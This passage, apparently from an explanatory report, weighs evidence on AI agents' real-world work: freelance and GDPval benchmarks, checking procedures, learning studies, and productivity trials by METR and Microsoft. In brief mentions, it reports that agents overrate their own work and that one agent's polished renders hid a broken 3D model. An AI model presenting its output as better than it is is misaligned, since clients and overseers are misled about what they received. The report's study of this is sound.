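In a separate sample of 10,000 requests, half of those to the agent asked for something new, such as a report or a program, compared with 26% of those to Search. But the researchers again left out requests for which the agent only did research, which removes many of the simpler ones. OpenAI found that many work messages to ChatGPT also concern occupations other than the user's, so people probably do use assistants for unfamiliar work, but it is uncertain how much more they do so with an agent.

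### Would a client accept the work?

A test against paid work can measure quality more directly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses as its standard 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote jobs. The projects include product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project took the professional 29 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200. Many are therefore about the size of job that a sports club might hire someone to do.

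Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's by this standard.

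The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper jobs. Later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model it released in November 2026.

| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate |
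|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. The choice of model now matters a lot, because Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score.

Better working conditions account for some of the early increase. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software that designers use. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a powerful graphics chip. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. The testers found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. Someone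 using an agent at home can do something similar by asking a second agent to open the finished files and compare them with the brief.

### What goes wrong on the other projects

Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents by the problems the evaluators described. A deliverable could have several problems.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
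| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

Some failures were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others submitted drawings made of basic shapes or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The agents did better on logos, sound effects, reports and interactive charts. Many failures happened because an agent could not check its own work, particularly when checking meant viewing a building from all sides or playing a game.

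By mid-2026 the mistakes had become harder to see. In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a convincing picture, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. The agent made the pictures with an image generator, so they looked good enough that a client who saw nothing else would have accepted the work, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

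Fable 5.2 still fails on 59% of the freelance projects. Its failures probably include fewer corrupt files and more problems like the ring's prongs, which a customer without training may miss. Fable 5.1 completed only 17.9% of the projects, and Fable 5.2's better ability to interpret images may explain part of the improvement. On a test of reading charts, Fable 5.2 scored 73%, compared with 45% for Fable 5.1.

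It isn't safe to rely on another AI to judge the result. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The testers adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models, then tried it on two new ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help someone choose the better of two drafts, but it was much worse at deciding whether either was good enough.

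Success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a project's length was a poor guide to whether an agent would succeed. This can be consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a small chance of error at each step made long jobs fail, because the hours a person needs are not the same as the number of steps an agent needs. An agent can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet agents in mid-2026 could not reliably transcribe music, which a trained musician does quickly. A club should therefore judge a job by its type, and by whether the agent can inspect what it makes, before considering its size.

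The test leaves out work that requires talking to a client or cooperating with a team, and it contains a lot of visual work because evaluators had to be able to judge the results on a screen. Evaluators also saw the professional's version beside the agent's, which helped them decide in 11 minutes on average, but a customer who gives the job only to an agent has no second version to compare.

The evaluators of the 2025 agents agreed 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often, because both would reject nearly everything. Agreement matters more now that many results are close to acceptable, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to become harder to reach as the agents' work grew more complex.

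### Why GDPval gives higher scores

AI did much better on OpenAI's GDPval, the source of the 72% in Mollick's example, than it did on the freelance projects at the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both tests with APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and law work from the company Mercor.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
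| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual result | Documents, spreadsheets and presentations | A written answer | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Relevant files among many irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74% on GDPval. Experts preferred its work to a professional's on 60% of tasks and rated the two equal on another 14%. Newer models would probably do better, and Brand and Burnham already thought GDPval was closer to being too easy than the other two tests.

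GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer. The agent receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant health standards online and returns another spreadsheet. A real account manager might also have to find the current price list, remember that this customer pays late and ask whether the delivery date is flexible. The experts who wrote the tasks had already done that work for the agent by deciding what it needed to know.

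The kind of product required seems to explain more of the difference in scores than the instructions or the length of the task. AI has had much more success with text and spreadsheets than with video and 3D models, where an error in one frame or one wall can make the whole product unusable. Complete instructions can't explain the whole difference, because the freelance projects have them too. Length can't either, because the APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest and still gave a much lower score than GDPval. That low score fits the idea that irrelevant files make a task harder, but the APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them difficult for AI, so we can't tell how much the files lowered the score.

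The sports club's promotional video resembles a freelance project. Its grant application resembles a GDPval task if all the documents are attached, but is closer to an APEX-Agents task if the agent first has to find last year's accounts among 400 files. The club can make that job easier by putting the right files in a separate folder beforehand.

None of the three tests lets the agent discuss the job with the person who wants it. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if agents score highly, people will spend more time planning, delegating and checking, but they do not take high scores as a sign that AI can replace whole jobs. A newer test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), supports some caution. It gave six models tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities,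 met the standard it expects of its employees.

### Trying an agent before hiring someone

A 41% success rate can be high enough to justify trying an agent first, even though it would be unacceptable in a professional. Suppose a designer would charge the club $200 for its tournament poster, and finding and briefing the designer takes an hour. If the organiser values an hour at $30, the fee and the hour together are equivalent to 460 minutes of the organiser's time. Briefing the agent and checking its poster takes 40 minutes.

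If the poster is worth at least what the designer would cost, the expected gain from trying the agent is

0.41 × 460 − 40 = 149 minutes,

or about $75. The attempt therefore makes sense if running the agent costs less than $75. Someone whose subscription already covers it pays nothing extra. At the budgets in the mid-2026 test, up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, the price could decide the matter. Anthropic has since lowered its prices, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts the newer model at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes.

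The average rate is only a rough guide to any one task, since a poster is probably easier for an agent than a 3D model of a clubhouse. The test also gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough, but such work can still be useful. A club may be happy with a poster that is below professional standard, and even a rejected draft can help a designer understand what the club wants.

The calculation depends on whether the organiser can recognise a bad result. The organiser can read the date and place on a poster, print a copy and see whether the text is legible from across the room. Errors in a floor plan are harder to spot. A wall drawn 20 centimetres too short looks fine on paper and may cost thousands once a builder has followed the plan. The club can still use an agent to try out layouts, but it should pay a professional to measure the site and draw the final plan.

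### Are small paid jobs moving in-house?

If people try an agent first, freelancers and agencies will probably lose some of their smallest jobs. *How AI quietly pulls small jobs back inside the firm*, a November 2025 essay, argues that this is already happening. Its examples include a one-page competitor summary, web page text and a small software fix. Companies used to send such jobs to suppliers, but now an employee does a first version with AI. That version is often good enough that the company never asks for a quote, so suppliers lose the work without any contract being cancelled.

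The essay attributes this to the effort of getting work done inside a large organisation. A two-hour job may require finding time in a colleague's schedule, discussing what the job is for and getting a manager's approval. Paying a supplier avoided much of that. With AI, the employee who needs the text can draft it and ask a specialist only to edit or approve it, while hiring a supplier still involves contracts, briefings and security checks.

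A simple example shows how the choice can change. Suppose an hour of an employee's time costs $50:

| Way of getting a two-hour job done | Employee time | Supplier's fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague | 2 hours of work and 3 of coordination | None | $250 |
| Hire a supplier | 1.5 hours of briefing and checking | $150 | $225 |
| Do it with AI | 1 hour of briefing and checking | None | $50 |

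The supplier is slightly cheaper than the colleague, but AI is much cheaper than both. Suppliers can use AI too, and might cut their fee to $50. Hiring one would still cost $125, because the customer would still spend 1.5 hours of their own time. By the same reasoning, AI should take small jobs away from specialists within the company. The essay describes this as a change in their role from producing work to editing it.

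The argument is plausible, but the essay contains almost no evidence. It mentions firms with 25% to 30% less revenue in 2025 and calls this anecdotal. It doesn't identify the firms or rule out other causes, such as clients with smaller budgets. It also promotes DeepFlow, a business the writer is involved in, so the writer has a commercial reason to claim that AI is reorganising companies.

The freelance test suggests a limit to the claim. When the essay came out, the best agents could complete only about one in forty of those projects, so companies could not have relied on AI alone for many videos or product designs. The GDPval scores indicate that short texts and summaries were a more realistic target. Fable 5.2 puts a much wider range of jobs at risk.

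In interviews, some users of Perplexity's agent said it had replaced outside specialists and that they spent 120 to 750 times less on such work. At those ratios, a $1,200 bill would fall to between $1.60 and $10, which could pay for the agent but hardly for the user's own time. The figures are also the recollections of a few active users, and they don't show how many of the jobs would otherwise have gone to an outside specialist.

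Much of the work employees do with AI may be new, as with the lawsuits filed without a lawyer. A marketing employee who drafts ten versions of a web page with AI might previously have ordered one from an agency, or none. The number of small jobs employees do with AI is therefore a poor measure of how much work suppliers have lost.

Payment records would be a better test. Researchers could follow the same companies before and after they start paying for AI, and compare their spending on outside copywriting with their spending on something AI can't do, such as photographing an event. If only copywriting falls, AI is the likely reason. If both fall by the same amount, the companies are probably cutting costs generally. Researchers would also need to count contracts, because spending can fall when suppliers lower their prices, even if they keep every client.

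## Checking the output and keeping the knowledge to check it

An assistant can finish a two-hour task in seconds, but the person can't safely use the result until they have checked it. If checking takes 100 minutes, they save at most 20 minutes, even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

Some results are easy to check, such as a program that merges duplicate member records or a sentence quoted from an insurance policy. But a program that runs without an error message may still merge the records of two sisters who share an address, so the ten members the treasurer looks up should include some difficult cases.

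Checking a judgement can take nearly as much work as making it. If an assistant concludes from the largest trial, which found almost no effect, that an exercise barely helps tendon pain, a physiotherapist has to read most of the papers on the exercise to decide whether that trial deserves so much weight.

In many tasks, only part of the work is easy to check, and a person can hand over just that part. The assistant could extract the facts about each trial, and the physiotherapist could check those facts and then weigh the trials without its help.

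### A procedure for checking

1. Before handing over the task, write down what the result must pass. The physiotherapist might require that three known trials appear, that every figure has a page number, and that a sample of 20 figures contains no more than one error.
2. Run the cheap tests on the whole result. A spreadsheet can flag every percentage above 100 and every trial that more patients finished than started.
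3. Open the sources behind the claims that carry the conclusion, meaning those that would change the decision if they were false.
4. Redo a random sample of the rest.
5. Stop when another check would cost more than the loss it is likely to prevent.

The first step, deciding what would justify rejecting a result, comes before the work because a polished result is persuasive even when it is wrong, as with the brand recommendations at BCG. Someone who can't decide this in advance should expect checking to take a lot of effort, or should first work out what they want.

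It is best to redo the sample without looking at the assistant's answers, because people can overlook errors when they already have an answer, as the clinical trial coordinators seem to have done.

To find missing entries, the person has to start from the sources instead of the output. The treasurer could pick ten names from the old membership list and look for them in the new one. The physiotherapist could open two papers at random and see whether their main results are in the table.

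### Redoing 20 of 200 figures

Suppose the assistant extracts 200 figures from the thirty papers. The physiotherapist chooses 20 at random, spends three minutes redoing each, and finds no errors. If a share r of the figures were wrong, the chance of choosing 20 correct ones in a row would be about

(1 − r)^20.

The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time:

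(1 − r)^20 = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

If an hour of checking finds no errors, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 14%, or 28 wrong figures. The formula slightly overstates this limit because it ignores the size of the table, and an exact calculation for 200 figures gives 26. Dividing 3 by the number of figures redone is a good shortcut, which gives 15% here.

| Figures redone, all correct | Time | Highest plausible error rate (formula) | Most wrong figures in a table of 200 (exact) |
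|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 13.9% | 26 |
| 40 | 2 hours | 7.2% | 12 |
| 60 | 3 hours | 4.9% | 8 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 3.0% | 4 |

When a check finds an error, the cause of the error matters more than the new error rate. If the assistant copied a score from before treatment, it may have made the same mistake with other papers that have similar tables, and the physiotherapist can check those first.

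The sample should consist of randomly chosen figures rather than all the figures from randomly chosen papers. Suppose the assistant got every figure wrong in four of the thirty papers, about 27 figures in total. Checking every figure in three random papers means checking about 20 figures, with a 64% chance of missing all four bad papers. Checking 20 figures chosen at random from the whole table reduces the chance of missing every error to about 5%.

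To decide when to stop, the physiotherapist needs a best guess of the error rate, and this is lower than the 14% limit. A common rule is to add one to the number of errors found and two to the number of checks, then divide the first by the second, which gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The rule assumes that every error rate was equally likely beforehand, so someone who has had good results with the assistant might guess lower. At 4.5%, another three-minute check is worth doing only if a wrong figure would be worse than losing 66 minutes (3/0.045). A wrong figure from a small trial probably wouldn't be, but one from the largest trial could change the advice to dozens of patients. The physiotherapist should therefore check every figure from that trial and can then stop.

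### Review time at work

Workers also report that checking AI output limits their gains. The European Central Bank asked employees and self-employed people aged 18 to 64 about AI in its June 2026 consumer survey, and published the results in *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more, and 47% said the quality of their work improved. Those who saw no increase in output most often cited the time spent checking and correcting AI results. Others said AI did not suit their tasks or they worried about losing control of the work.

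EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* adds that 62% of the people who completed more work attributed this to help with information, and 51% said tasks took less effort. The bank asked about quantity and quality separately, so the share of users who reported gains in both could be anywhere from 3% to 47%.

The survey relied on people's impressions of their own work and did not record how long they spent checking. It can't show whether people who saw no gain were more careful or had tasks that were harder to check. Some of those who completed more may have checked less and left errors for others to find.

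### Unchecked work passed to colleagues

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines "workslop" as poorly vetted AI output that colleagues must spend significant effort interpreting or correcting. Suppose an employee skips a 20-minute check and sends a report to five colleagues, each of whom loses 15 minutes because of a wrong figure. The employee saves 20 minutes but the colleagues lose 75, so the company loses 55 minutes overall, although a survey of only the employee would record a gain.

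The recipients may also take longer to find the error than the sender would have, because they see only the finished report and don't know what the sender asked for, which files the assistant used or which parts looked doubtful. Programmers face a similar burden when code arrives faster than they can review it.

People have a reason to hide that they used AI, which makes the problem worse. Chow and colleagues cite research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if that colleague disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. If senders don't disclose it for this reason, recipients don't know that they should open the citations.

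A short note on what was and wasn't checked is more useful than a "made with AI" label. The physiotherapist could write, "I redid 20 of the 200 figures and found no errors, but I haven't checked whether the search missed any trials." A colleague then knows to check the search, and doesn't spend another hour on the same 20 figures.

### Learning from summaries and learning from search

All of this checking depends on what the person already knows. A physiotherapist who has treated tendon pain for years will question a figure showing that pain fell by eight points in a week, while a beginner may copy it. If people acquire that knowledge by doing the work themselves, delegating that work could gradually make them worse at checking.

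*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested part of this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants researched a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, using either a chatbot or a conventional web search, then wrote advice for a friend. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, the chatbot users showed shallower knowledge, wrote less informative advice and cared less about it. The researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and software that analysed the texts.

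In some of the experiments, both groups received the same facts, so the chatbot's omissions can't fully explain the difference. Melumad and Yun attribute it to the work that a summary saves. People who read several web pages have to work out how they fit together, and may notice that two disagree. Providing links did not make people do this work. In an experiment with about 800 people in which ChatGPT linked to its sources, only about one in four participants clicked on any of the links.

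People who need the knowledge might make more effort than the participants did. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The experiments also measured what people wrote soon after their research, not what they remembered months later. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist not involved in the experiments, told Science News Explores that chatbot users would get some of the benefits of web search if they followed the links or checked the facts.

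Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, studied people for longer and tested what they had learned. They randomly assigned participants to use either ChatGPT or Google to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. The Google group added "-ai" to each search to remove Google's AI summaries. Everyone kept a diary of how they looked for information. The final test had nine multiple-choice questions and four open-ended ones, which included comparing meal plans and writing a three-day plan.

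The ChatGPT group learned less on average, especially on questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. The gap on those questions is the most relevant result here, because judging which of two meal plans is more nutritious is very similar to checking an assistant's work. The diaries suggest that the group learned less because ChatGPT tended to supply finished products, such as a meal plan, more than the principles behind them, and because its users explored less of the subject. They also felt less in control of what they read.

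A person who asks for a meal plan because they want dinner loses nothing by this. But the participants' task was to learn, and they could have asked ChatGPT for principles, comparisons and practice questions. The result therefore reflects how people use a chatbot without guidance more than what they could learn from one.

Studies of teaching are more favourable to AI. *The calculator analogy* describes four large reviews from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 participants in total. The aids appeared to raise knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations, but the review rated the evidence as very low certainty, and results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a large benefit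 or a substantial harm. Findings about tutors that make students answer questions also may not apply to assistants that answer for them.

### What remains when the tool is gone

People might learn to check information by watching an assistant do it well. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI system of the same name that helps people decide whether a claim in the news is true. The experiment divided 961 Americans into four groups. One group received the system's verdict with supporting sources, another used the system to examine the evidence step by step, a third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked the claim on their own with whatever websites and tools they normally use. Ten days later, participants judged five new claims without any tool.

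| | Correct right after the session | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Step-by-step AI guidance | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

People using the tool were right far more often than those who had only read the news, but they did no better on new claims without it, even if it had guided them through every step. They had also forgotten much of what they learned about the original claims. In the group that received verdicts, accuracy on those claims fell from 85% to 58%.

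The people who searched for themselves did best in the end, but this comparison is much weaker. The researchers recruited them later, so they were not randomly assigned to this group. Only 46% of them came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, and those who came back may have been more capable. For this to explain the entire gap, the people who stayed away would have had to average about 47%, bringing the whole group's average down to 61%. That is possible but seems unlikely, since 47% is well below the average for people who had only read the news. This group had also practised without Althea, so the final test was more like their practice than like that of the two AI groups.

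Searching alone isn't always good training either. Churina and colleagues cite earlier research that found that asking people to search online for evidence can make them more likely to believe false claims.

The experiment gives little support to the fear that assistants destroy existing skills. The two AI groups judged new claims about as well as the people who had read unrelated news, so one session had brought no lasting improvement but had not made them worse. The result was similar for the BCG consultants who had used ChatGPT. But in a longer study that Churina and colleagues cite, 67 people discussed news with a persuasive AI over a month, and their accuracy without help had fallen significantly by the fourth week. That study was small, and talking to an AI built to persuade differs from asking for a table of figures.

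### Asking colleagues less often

People also learn to judge work by asking colleagues, who can catch an error that neither the assistant nor its user would notice. Chow and colleagues tested whether using AI makes people less likely to ask. In their study, 248 knowledge workers read short descriptions of work situations and rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help in each, giving 2,444 responses in total. The descriptions varied the task, whether the worker had used AI and whether colleagues could see it.

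Participants were less willing to ask when the worker in the description had used AI, especially for brainstorming. Willingness dropped more among employees without managerial duties than among managers. Participants were more willing to ask when the worker had used AI in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it.

These are intentions in imagined situations, and people may behave differently at work. Asking colleagues less can also be an improvement, because every question takes up their time and an assistant can explain a spreadsheet formula well. The loss is greater when the colleague knows something the assistant doesn't, such as why the company abandoned the same idea two years ago. An employee could keep having those conversations by using the assistant for the formula and taking the finished analysis to the colleague with a specific question, such as "Which of these assumptions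 would you doubt?"

### Which tasks are worth practising

Nobody needs to stay good at everything. In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, borrows a distinction between work and the gym from the AI researcher Daniel Meissler. Someone whose job is to move heavy objects across a room should use a forklift, but not at the gym, where the purpose is to lift the weights. Schneier recommends AI for tasks that simply have to get done, provided it can do them reliably. A student's policy memo is a gym task, because it is written only for practice.

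By this test, the treasurer can hand over the membership list. Merging duplicates teaches little that the treasurer will use again, and checking ten known members is enough to verify the result. A physiotherapist who reads trials to improve as a clinician gets part of the benefit from doing the reading.

Many tasks are both work and practice. One reader of Schneier's essay replied that people mostly develop skills as a side effect of getting something done. A programmer who finds a bug by hand also learns how the rest of the code works, but doesn't learn this if an assistant finds the bug. Similarly, years of writing have taught Schneier to recognise an essay that sounds good but makes no sense, while students mistake fluent prose for good ideas. Writing a routine report may therefore also be the practice that lets someone judge such reports later.

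Before handing over a kind of task for good, it helps to ask whether anyone will have to judge similar results in future, and how that person will learn to do it. The treasurer's successor will manage without practice, but a clinic that gives all its reading to an assistant will eventually depend on people who have never read a trial closely to check the assistant's summaries.

Checking a random sample can provide some of that practice. The physiotherapist who redoes 20 figures has to open the papers, find the right tables and work out what the researchers measured. Reading one of those trials in full and writing down a verdict before looking at the assistant's would add perhaps an hour. A junior colleague could do the same exercise and compare results with the physiotherapist.

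## Whether saved time becomes more output at work

An employee who writes a two-hour report in one hour saves an hour, but the employer gains nothing if the report then waits a week for approval, or if the employee spends the hour on slides that nobody needs. Productivity therefore depends on how people use the time they save and on what happens to their work after they finish it. Researchers measure this in several ways, all of which can give misleading results.

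| Method | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | How much people think AI helps them | People misjudge how long the work would have taken without it |
| Usage logs | What people did with AI, with an estimate of the time by hand | The estimate may be too high, and the logs leave out work done without AI |
| Trials on set tasks | Time and quality on a task the researchers chose | The task may be rare in the person's real job |
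| Trials in ordinary jobs | How working habits change when chance decides who gets the tool | Hours and emails are easier to count than useful results |
| Payroll and company records | Pay, hours, jobs and finished products | Users may differ from non-users, and a gain may not reach anyone's pay |

Most of the large gains in earlier sections, such as those of the BCG consultants, come from trials on set tasks. These trials are the best way to test whether a tool can save time on a task, but their participants have no colleagues waiting for the result and no other work to fill the time they save.

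### Developers who felt faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied something closer to real work. They recruited 16 open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. They randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers had an average of five years' experience with these projects and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with two Claude models.

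The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The slowdown was also measured among people who knew their own code far better than any assistant did, and according to Cunningham's theory, that is when a chatbot helps least. The misjudgement matters more for interpreting other studies, because if experienced professionals can use a tool for months and mistake a loss for a gain, surveys of how much time AI saves are weak evidence.

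Becker and several colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
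| Later trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI made developers faster. METR thinks AI probably did, and that the trial understates the gain because it left out many of the tasks that suited AI best. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers refused to take part at all, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

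Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten tasks take 120 hours by hand and 76 with AI, a saving of 37%. If the developer keeps the two 20-hour tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 10%.

Some developers also found it hard to report how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

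Anyone can run a small version of this trial by listing tasks in advance and tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, but it will detect only very large effects. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and an uncertainty range of 37 percentage points. The range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a trial with 20 similar tasks would have a range of about 130 points. Even a tool that saved half the time could appear to make no difference.

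### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

The two answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people do. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would otherwise take ten, although the project hardly needs it. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week, 10 of them with AI at three times their usual speed. They complete work that would normally take 60 hours, a gain of 50%. If 20 of those 60 hours would have gone to tasks that are only half as valuable, the gain in value is 25%.

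Even the reported gains in value are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

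Usage logs don't depend on people's memories, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Tamkin and McCrory developed a method at Anthropic in 2025 in which a language model makes this estimate. METR (2026) applied the same measure to 5,305 sessions in which seven members of its staff used Claude Code during January 2026:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI.

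The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 for different people. METR told the model to ignore failed work and repairs to the agent's own mistakes, which the Perplexity estimates of time saved had counted as savings. The model's estimates were still usually too high. On 34 sessions, most were longer than people's estimates, though typically within a factor of two to three.

METR calls the time-savings factor a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity, partly because the staff used Claude Code for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one person METR examined, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time all the work would have taken by hand. At that share, a factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1 if the extra work were worthless.

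Total output also depends on the part of the working day that AI doesn't speed up. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, four times as fast as before, and spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours instead of eight, so the researcher is 2.5 times as productive.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding and four hours in meetings, and an AI assistant cuts the coding to one hour. The same work then takes five hours instead of eight, which is 1.6 times as fast. The researcher becomes 2.5 times as productive only if there is enough equally valuable coding to fill the three free hours, and that coding needs no further meetings.

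### Less time on email

Microsoft recruited 66 large companies for a trial of Copilot, its assistant for email, documents and video meetings, between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers, half of whom were chosen at random to receive Copilot. The companies agreed to keep the two groups separate for six months, but workers could use Copilot as much or as little as they liked. The researchers tracked workers' activity in Microsoft's programs but did not see the content of their work.

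Before the trial, people spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Receiving Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, which is the intention-to-treat effect and includes people who never opened it. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. As in the hospital chatbot trial, the second number is the first divided by the increase in the share of users. With the more exact figures, 1.29 divided by 3.56 is 0.36, so giving people Copilot raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. (Some people in the comparison group obtained it too.)

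This calculation assumes that only regular users saved time. But more than 90% of the people who received Copilot used it at least once, so roughly half used it only occasionally. If each occasional user saved half an hour a week, they would account for about 0.25 of the 1.29 hours, and regular users would have saved about 2.9 hours each, not 3.6. For a manager thinking of buying Copilot for a whole department, the 1.3-hour figure is more suitable because some employees will rarely use it.

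In the abstract of another version of the paper by Dillon and colleagues, the sample is 6,000 workers, and the reduction is 1.4 hours across everyone who received Copilot and 3 hours, or 25%, for those who used it. Dividing 1.4 by 3 implies that about 47% of recipients used it, so that version probably counts less frequent users as well.

The time spent on email changed far more than most other habits:

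| Weekly average, except the last row | Before the trial | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change |
| Documents finished | 0.8 | No clear change |
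| Time to finish a document with colleagues | 12 days | −3 days |

Regular users spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before. Some of the saving may come from how Dillon and colleagues measured time. They counted an email session as lasting until the person had gone 15 minutes without opening a message, so someone who opened a message every ten minutes all morning would be recorded as spending the whole morning on email. Regular users had fewer email sessions, which can reduce the measured time even if they read for just as long.

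People used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it can summarise the discussion, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is because shortening a meeting requires other people to agree, while anyone can change how they handle their own inbox. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Meetings didn't change among people with more such colleagues either, but on average only 37% of their close colleagues had it.

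Workers' companies also predicted how much they used Copilot better than their own earlier habits did. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another. Dillon and colleagues could not tell whether training, management or something else caused the difference.

The trial is strong evidence that an early assistant changed how people spent their time, though several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. It is much weaker evidence about output. People did not finish more documents, and nobody measured whether they served more customers or made better decisions in the time they saved.

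### Pay and hours in Denmark

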